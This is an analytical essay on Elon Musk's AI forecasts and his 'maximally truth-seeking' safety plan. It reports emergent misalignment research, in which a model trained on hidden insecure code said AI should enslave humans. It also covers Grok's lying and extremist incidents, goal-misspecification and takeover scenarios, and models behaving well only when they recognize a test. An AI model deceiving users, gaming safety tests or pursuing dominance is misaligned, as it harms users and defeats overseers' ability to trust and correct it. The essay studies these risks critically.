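### Savings, ownership and the end of money

Musk advised against saving for retirement, saying it will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". But his conclusion requires most of them to be true. For example, AI could pass every test of general intelligence while rents stayed high. Not saving is also the bigger risk, because someone who saves unnecessarily spends less than they could have, while someone who needs savings and has none will be poor in old age.

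Musk's own theory is a reason to save more. If machines do the work, the income that used to go to workers goes to the machines' owners, and ordinary people usually become owners by buying shares. Musk himself is a clear example. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's first day of share trading in June 2026 took his wealth above $1.1 trillion. In the March talk, Diamandis called it ironic that money was losing its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire. "Yeah, pretty much," Musk replied, and explained that his fortune is not cash in a bank but a percentage of companies he built. Those shares would still give him a say over factories and robots if dollars became worthless.

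Musk expects money to stop being relevant at some point, and compares that future to Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines provide for everyone and nobody needs a job. Fortune notes that Banks was a socialist. The novels begin long after the question of who owns the machines has been settled, and Musk would have to explain how to settle it.

In Musk's account, work would become optional. Fortune (2026) quoted him comparing it to growing vegetables in the back garden when the shop sells them, which presumes that everyone can already afford to buy vegetables.

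Musk also says AI will care about power and mass, "wattage and tonnage", instead of human currency. If so, energy and materials will still be scarce, and somebody will have to decide who gets them. People without a wage would need some claim on them, such as dollars, shares or an allowance of electricity.

He thinks an economy a thousand times bigger than today's would probably satisfy every human desire. At 26% annual growth, the economy would take 30 years to get that big. Yet in December 2025 he suggested that there might be no scarcity of goods or services within about five years. At the same growth rate, the economy would by then be only a little over three times as big as it is today.

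### Tenfold in ten years

Musk's forecast of tenfold growth, to which his only caveat was a third world war, would require the economy to double every three years. World output has recently grown at about 3% a year. At that rate, it would grow by 34% in a decade and take 78 years to grow tenfold. Even China grew by only about 14% in 2007, a boom year.

The strongest argument for Musk's number is that robots would remove an old limit on growth. An economy can build more factories quickly, but it can't quickly produce more adults to work in them. If it could manufacture workers, factories and workers could multiply together, and doubling every three years would no longer be absurd. For that to happen, Optimus or a similar robot would have to be able to do most jobs, including making more robots.

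Even then, slow progress in one area could hold back a whole country's growth, the same weakness as in the triple exponential. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth can depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on whatever machines can't provide, and that part of the economy increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows.

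Daron Acemoglu was more pessimistic. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate fewer than 5% of tasks in that time. That share already looks too low, given how much programming AI now does, so his estimate is not a good reason to dismiss Musk's.

Musk's decade began only in March 2026, and growth could speed up later, but every slow year raises the rate needed in the remaining years. If growth stayed at 3% for the first three years, it would have to average 37% for the other seven.

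### Why the unrest comes first

Musk expects unrest along with prosperity because so much change will frighten people, and because getting everything they want could mean that their jobs no longer matter. In March, Diamandis spoke of two to five years of civil unrest, with payments like those made during the COVID pandemic to support people.

Musk's order of events suggests a more specific danger, that office workers will lose their incomes before robots can do the physical work needed to make food, building and care much cheaper. An accountant who loses her job in 2027 might get excellent legal advice for almost nothing and still owe the same rent. Every delay to Optimus lengthens the wait for lower prices after people lose their jobs, unless office automation slows down too. Musk expects governments to send people cheques during that time, but he also says that AI moves at least ten times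 faster than governments do.

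## AI risk and the case for truth-seeking AI

In episode 220, Musk mentioned in passing that his forecast of universal high income assumes "we're in a benign scenario". He described that scenario as Roddenberry, not Cameron, referring to the creator of *Star Trek* and the director of *The Terminator*. He has also estimated the likelihood of a good or a terrible outcome.

### The same odds, put two ways

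In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 to 20%. According to Ray Data Co's summary, he was agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about AI. That October he gave the same odds that AI "goes bad", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’* (2024). By March 2026 he put the chance of a very good future at about 80% or higher, according to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026), a translation of the summit talk.

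This may not be a change of mind, since a 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity leaves an 80 to 90% chance that it doesn't. But if extinction is at 20% and a very good future at 80%, there is no room left for futures in which people survive but live badly, such as under a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone. In July 2026 Musk again put the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20%, according to Fong in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*. His odds hardly moved in more than two years, while his tone became much more cheerful. In the March talk he said that he may have dwelt too much on the negative side, but he also warned against complacency.

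Even at the low end of Musk's range, a 10% chance that AI kills 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. His range also includes one in six, the risk of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

Other people's estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, far higher than Musk does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Musk has never shown how he arrived at his estimate, and his agreement with Hinton adds little evidence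 if he simply adopted Hinton's number.

### Spectator or participant

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He registered xAI the same month. By that July he was saying he would pause AI development if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic. In December 2025 he told Diamandis and Blundin that his old advice to slow down was "pointless". He had concluded that "I can either be a spectator or a participant, but I can't stop it", and that as a participant he could at least try to steer it.

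He has a point, since one company staying out of AI does not stop the others. But Musk needs a leading model to have any influence, and the gigawatt clusters he builds to get one push his rivals to build faster. He also leaves out other things a very rich and famous person could do, such as paying for safety research or campaigning for a treaty.

Diamandis cited China as the reason slowing down was impossible, and competition with China is a serious obstacle. But by September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were all calling for a slower pace so that safeguards could catch up, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). An agreement among American companies would need only a few signatures, including Musk's.

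He described his change of mood as a decision "to be fatalistic and look on the bright side of life". The last words come from the song that men sing on their crosses at the end of Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Fatalism is hard to reconcile with trying to influence how AI develops. If Musk can affect the outcome, his optimism should depend on whether his plan for making AI safe is any good.

### What drove HAL mad

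In March 2024 Musk compared making an AGI to raising a child of godlike intelligence, and said the upbringing matters a great deal. His main rule for that upbringing is to make the AI "maximally truth seeking". If engineers force it to treat two contradictory statements as true, he says, "You will make it go insane."

His example is HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's account, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, without letting them find out about it, so it planned to deliver them dead. He was already using the story in 2024, according to Ray Data Co's summary.

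Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001* with Stanley Kubrick, gives the story some support. In the sequel, HAL's designer blames its breakdown on orders to lie. But HAL knew the truth and had two conflicting orders, which is a different problem from the contradictory beliefs in Musk's rule. Honesty might not have saved the crew either. In the film, HAL turns on them after lip-reading two astronauts' discussion of whether to disconnect it, and an honest computer could also object to being disconnected.

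Blundin also objected, "Turns out AI doesn't care about logic quite as much as that implies." In formal logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can prove any statement, so a machine that reasoned strictly from axioms might indeed break down. But language models learn from text in which people constantly contradict each other, and they can give inconsistent answers to two versions of a question without breaking down. Musk didn't reply to this and repeated his advice not to force AI to lie.

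*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is better evidence for that advice than HAL. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't tell them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but had users ask for insecure code for a computer security class, so that the assistant was no longer tricking them.

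This supports Musk's worry that teaching an AI to deceive in one area can damage its behavior elsewhere, but not his explanation, because the code contained no contradictory axioms. The model seems to have learned to act like an assistant that would sabotage a user. Other experiments have produced similar effects with harmful training material that involved no hidden code, so companies should avoid training models on bad behavior in general, not just dishonesty.

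An AI that believed only true things and never lied would still need goals. True beliefs would let it predict the results of its actions, but they wouldn't determine which results it should want. A doctor and a poisoner, for example, can agree on every fact about arsenic and still have different goals.

### Why interesting isn't safe

Musk's partial answer to AI risk, given in episode 220, is that AI should care about truth, curiosity and beauty, and that "if AI cares about those three things, it will care about us". In his view, truth will keep AI sane, curiosity will make it look after people because "we are more interesting than a bunch of rocks", and a sense of beauty will make the future great.

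Musk had made much of this argument when he launched xAI in 2023, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might scan everyone, run simulations and get rid of the originals. Once it had learned all it wanted to know about happy people, it could also move on to something else, as scientists who had studied happy rats went back to less pleasant experiments.

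Musk made a similar point later in episode 220, apparently without noticing, when he described an audience that finds humans very interesting but does nothing to help them. He suggested that if we live in a simulation, its makers will keep it running only while it is interesting. He added that terrible things could still happen in it, just as people eat popcorn while watching a film in which First World War soldiers are blown to bits.

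Musk thinks conscious life is very rare, because it evolved on Earth only just in time. The Sun may make the planet too hot in about 500 million years, roughly a tenth of the Earth's lifespan, so if evolution had been slightly slower, conscious life might never have appeared. A defender of Musk could argue that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would therefore have a strong reason not to destroy the only minds of this kind it knew about. This is a real argument against extinction, but it doesn't guarantee a benign outcome, since the AI could preserve the species by keeping a few thousand people in an enclosure.

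Musk prefers curiosity to moral rules because, as he said in 2023, anyone who tries to program morality has to ask whose morality it is. That reason deserves more sympathy, and Alexander agrees that permanently building one culture's values into a superintelligence would be creepy. But curiosity and beauty raise the same question. People disagree about art at least as much as about murder, and an AI might find a lifeless crystal planet more beautiful than a city.

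Diamandis offered a more direct solution, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's idea of giving AI a respect for all sentient life. Musk said yes to it but then left it off his list, though it would answer the fruit-fly objection much better than curiosity does. Diamandis also raised Hinton's hope of giving AI maternal instincts, since a mother is an intelligent being who gives way to a less intelligent one. Blundin found the maternal-instinct idea a little scary.

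Any of these proposals would still face Alexander's second objection, that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goal they intend. Suppose trainers reward an AI whenever it acts curious. It explores Mayan ruins in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test. But it may have learned to maximize its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. Once it is powerful enough, the easiest way to do that would be to empty the solar system. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. He acknowledges that whoever gives the orders might become a dictator.

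The LessWrong post *maximal curiousity is not useful* separates two reasons for wanting the truth. People usually want it because it helps them get something else, but a child who loves dinosaurs wants to know about them for their own sake. Musk's plan needs an AI with the child's kind of curiosity. An AI that is curious only because knowledge is useful already has some other goal, and its safety depends on what that goal is.

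Near the end of the interview, Musk called humans the "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Blundin said nobody would impair their bootloader, and Musk agreed that the AI might need it again. This incentive protects people only while AI can't restart without them. Musk expects robots to build robots and to solve AI's power and cooling problems, so by his own forecasts the protection would not last.

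### Many minds and the speed of light

Diamandis asked whether one superintelligence might dominate and suppress the others. Musk thought the speed of light made that difficult. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond through air or a vacuum, and a little over 200 through glass fiber. Even on Earth, he said, clusters of computers could never be completely synchronized, so there would be many minds.

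The physics is right. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometers away along the surface, so a signal takes around 100 milliseconds to get there through fiber. In that time, a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes 200 million cycles. Two clusters that far apart would spend most of their time waiting if they shared every intermediate step of a computation.

Diamandis had asked about dominance, but Musk answered with the number of minds. Many minds can still act as one power, as the British Empire did even though its governors in India waited months for letters from London. Copies of an AI would cooperate more easily, because if they had the same goals, each could work out what the others were likely to do without exchanging messages. One AI could also dominate from a single site. A signal crosses a kilometer of fiber in about five microseconds, and Musk's own company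 trains models on whole buildings full of chips at once.

If there are many AIs with different goals, Musk expects Darwinian competition among them. This works against his safety plan, because evolution favors whatever spreads best, and an AI that set aside land and electricity for humans because it found them interesting could lose ground to one that used them for more chips. Diamandis later asked whether American and Chinese superintelligences would cooperate or fight. Musk conceded that there might be "some Darwinian element" and suggested looking on the bright side.

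### Grok as a test of the principle

Musk has been able to try out his ideas on Grok, and it has gone wrong in public several times.

| Date | What happened | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had made the change without approval |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone had made an unauthorized change to its instructions |
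| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | A faulty update had made it echo extremist posts, and it was too eager to please users |
| Around January 2026 | Users had Grok make sexualized images of real women and some minors | Grok acts only on users' requests, and some prompts get round its rules |

The February case was the most direct violation of Musk's principle, because somebody at xAI, a company devoted to truth, had told its AI to ignore evidence about Musk. xAI removed the instruction after users found it. The episode shows that truth-seeking also depends on who can edit an AI's instructions and who checks them.

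Critics often cite the July case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss it in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that Grok had instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Musk complained that the deeper problem was the underlying model, and he planned to train new versions on cleaned-up data. Grok also sometimes answered as though it were Musk, and xAI eventually had to tell it not to look up his opinions on controversial topics. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI to seek truth does not make it robustly care about truth.

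The July 2025 incident was not a fair trial of Musk's whole plan, because a few lines of instructions are not the careful upbringing he has in mind. It does show that a model told to state bold truths can boldly state falsehoods if it has also learned to please its users. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that succeeding in making AI value truth would be worse. They say a superintelligence that valued truth above everything would kill people, because happy, healthy humans are an inefficient way to produce truths.

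The images point to a gap in the principle itself. An AI needs some concern for a stranger when deciding whether to undress them in a photograph, and neither accurate beliefs nor curiosity provides that concern.

xAI's written safety policy is also surprisingly relaxed about honesty. The risk management framework it published in August 2025 uses MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie and compares its answer with what it says when nobody is pressing it. The framework allowed xAI to release a model as long as it lied less than half the time on this test. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, according to xAI's own model card, which came out six weeks after the model did. MASK is designed to provoke lies and other companies' models do badly on it too, so the figure doesn't mean that Grok lies in 43% of ordinary conversations. Still, it is an odd limit for a company whose founder thinks lying drives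 AI insane. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, called the framework "no good very bad" in *AI #132 Part 2*.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI training, gave xAI a D in both editions of its AI Safety Index released the year the framework appeared. The best grade any company got was a C+. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so the D is hard to attribute to hostility toward him.

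### Letting rivals mark the homework

Musk made his most practical safety proposal after the *Moonshots* interviews. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks about safety and get a week or two of early access to each other's models. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem a rival had flagged, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026). Musk argued that officials who don't build advanced AI would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release.

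He returned to the idea in September, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). Rivals would do the safety testing that each company now does for itself. Cooperativa.cl's *Elon Musk propuso "inmediato" testeo mutuo de seguridad entre los gigantes* (2026) adds that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chinese companies to take part.

This is a better plan than relying on curiosity, because it doesn't assume that anyone has got an AI's goals right. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. OpenAI and Anthropic showed that this can work when they tested each other's released models in 2025. But companies that depend on each other's approval might agree to go easy on one another, or invent problems to delay a competitor. Two weeks is also a short time to find a flaw that rarely appears, especially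 if the model behaves well because it recognizes a test.

Musk said the system should start immediately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon already share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not share their unreleased models through it. xAI was not a member when Musk made the proposal in July.
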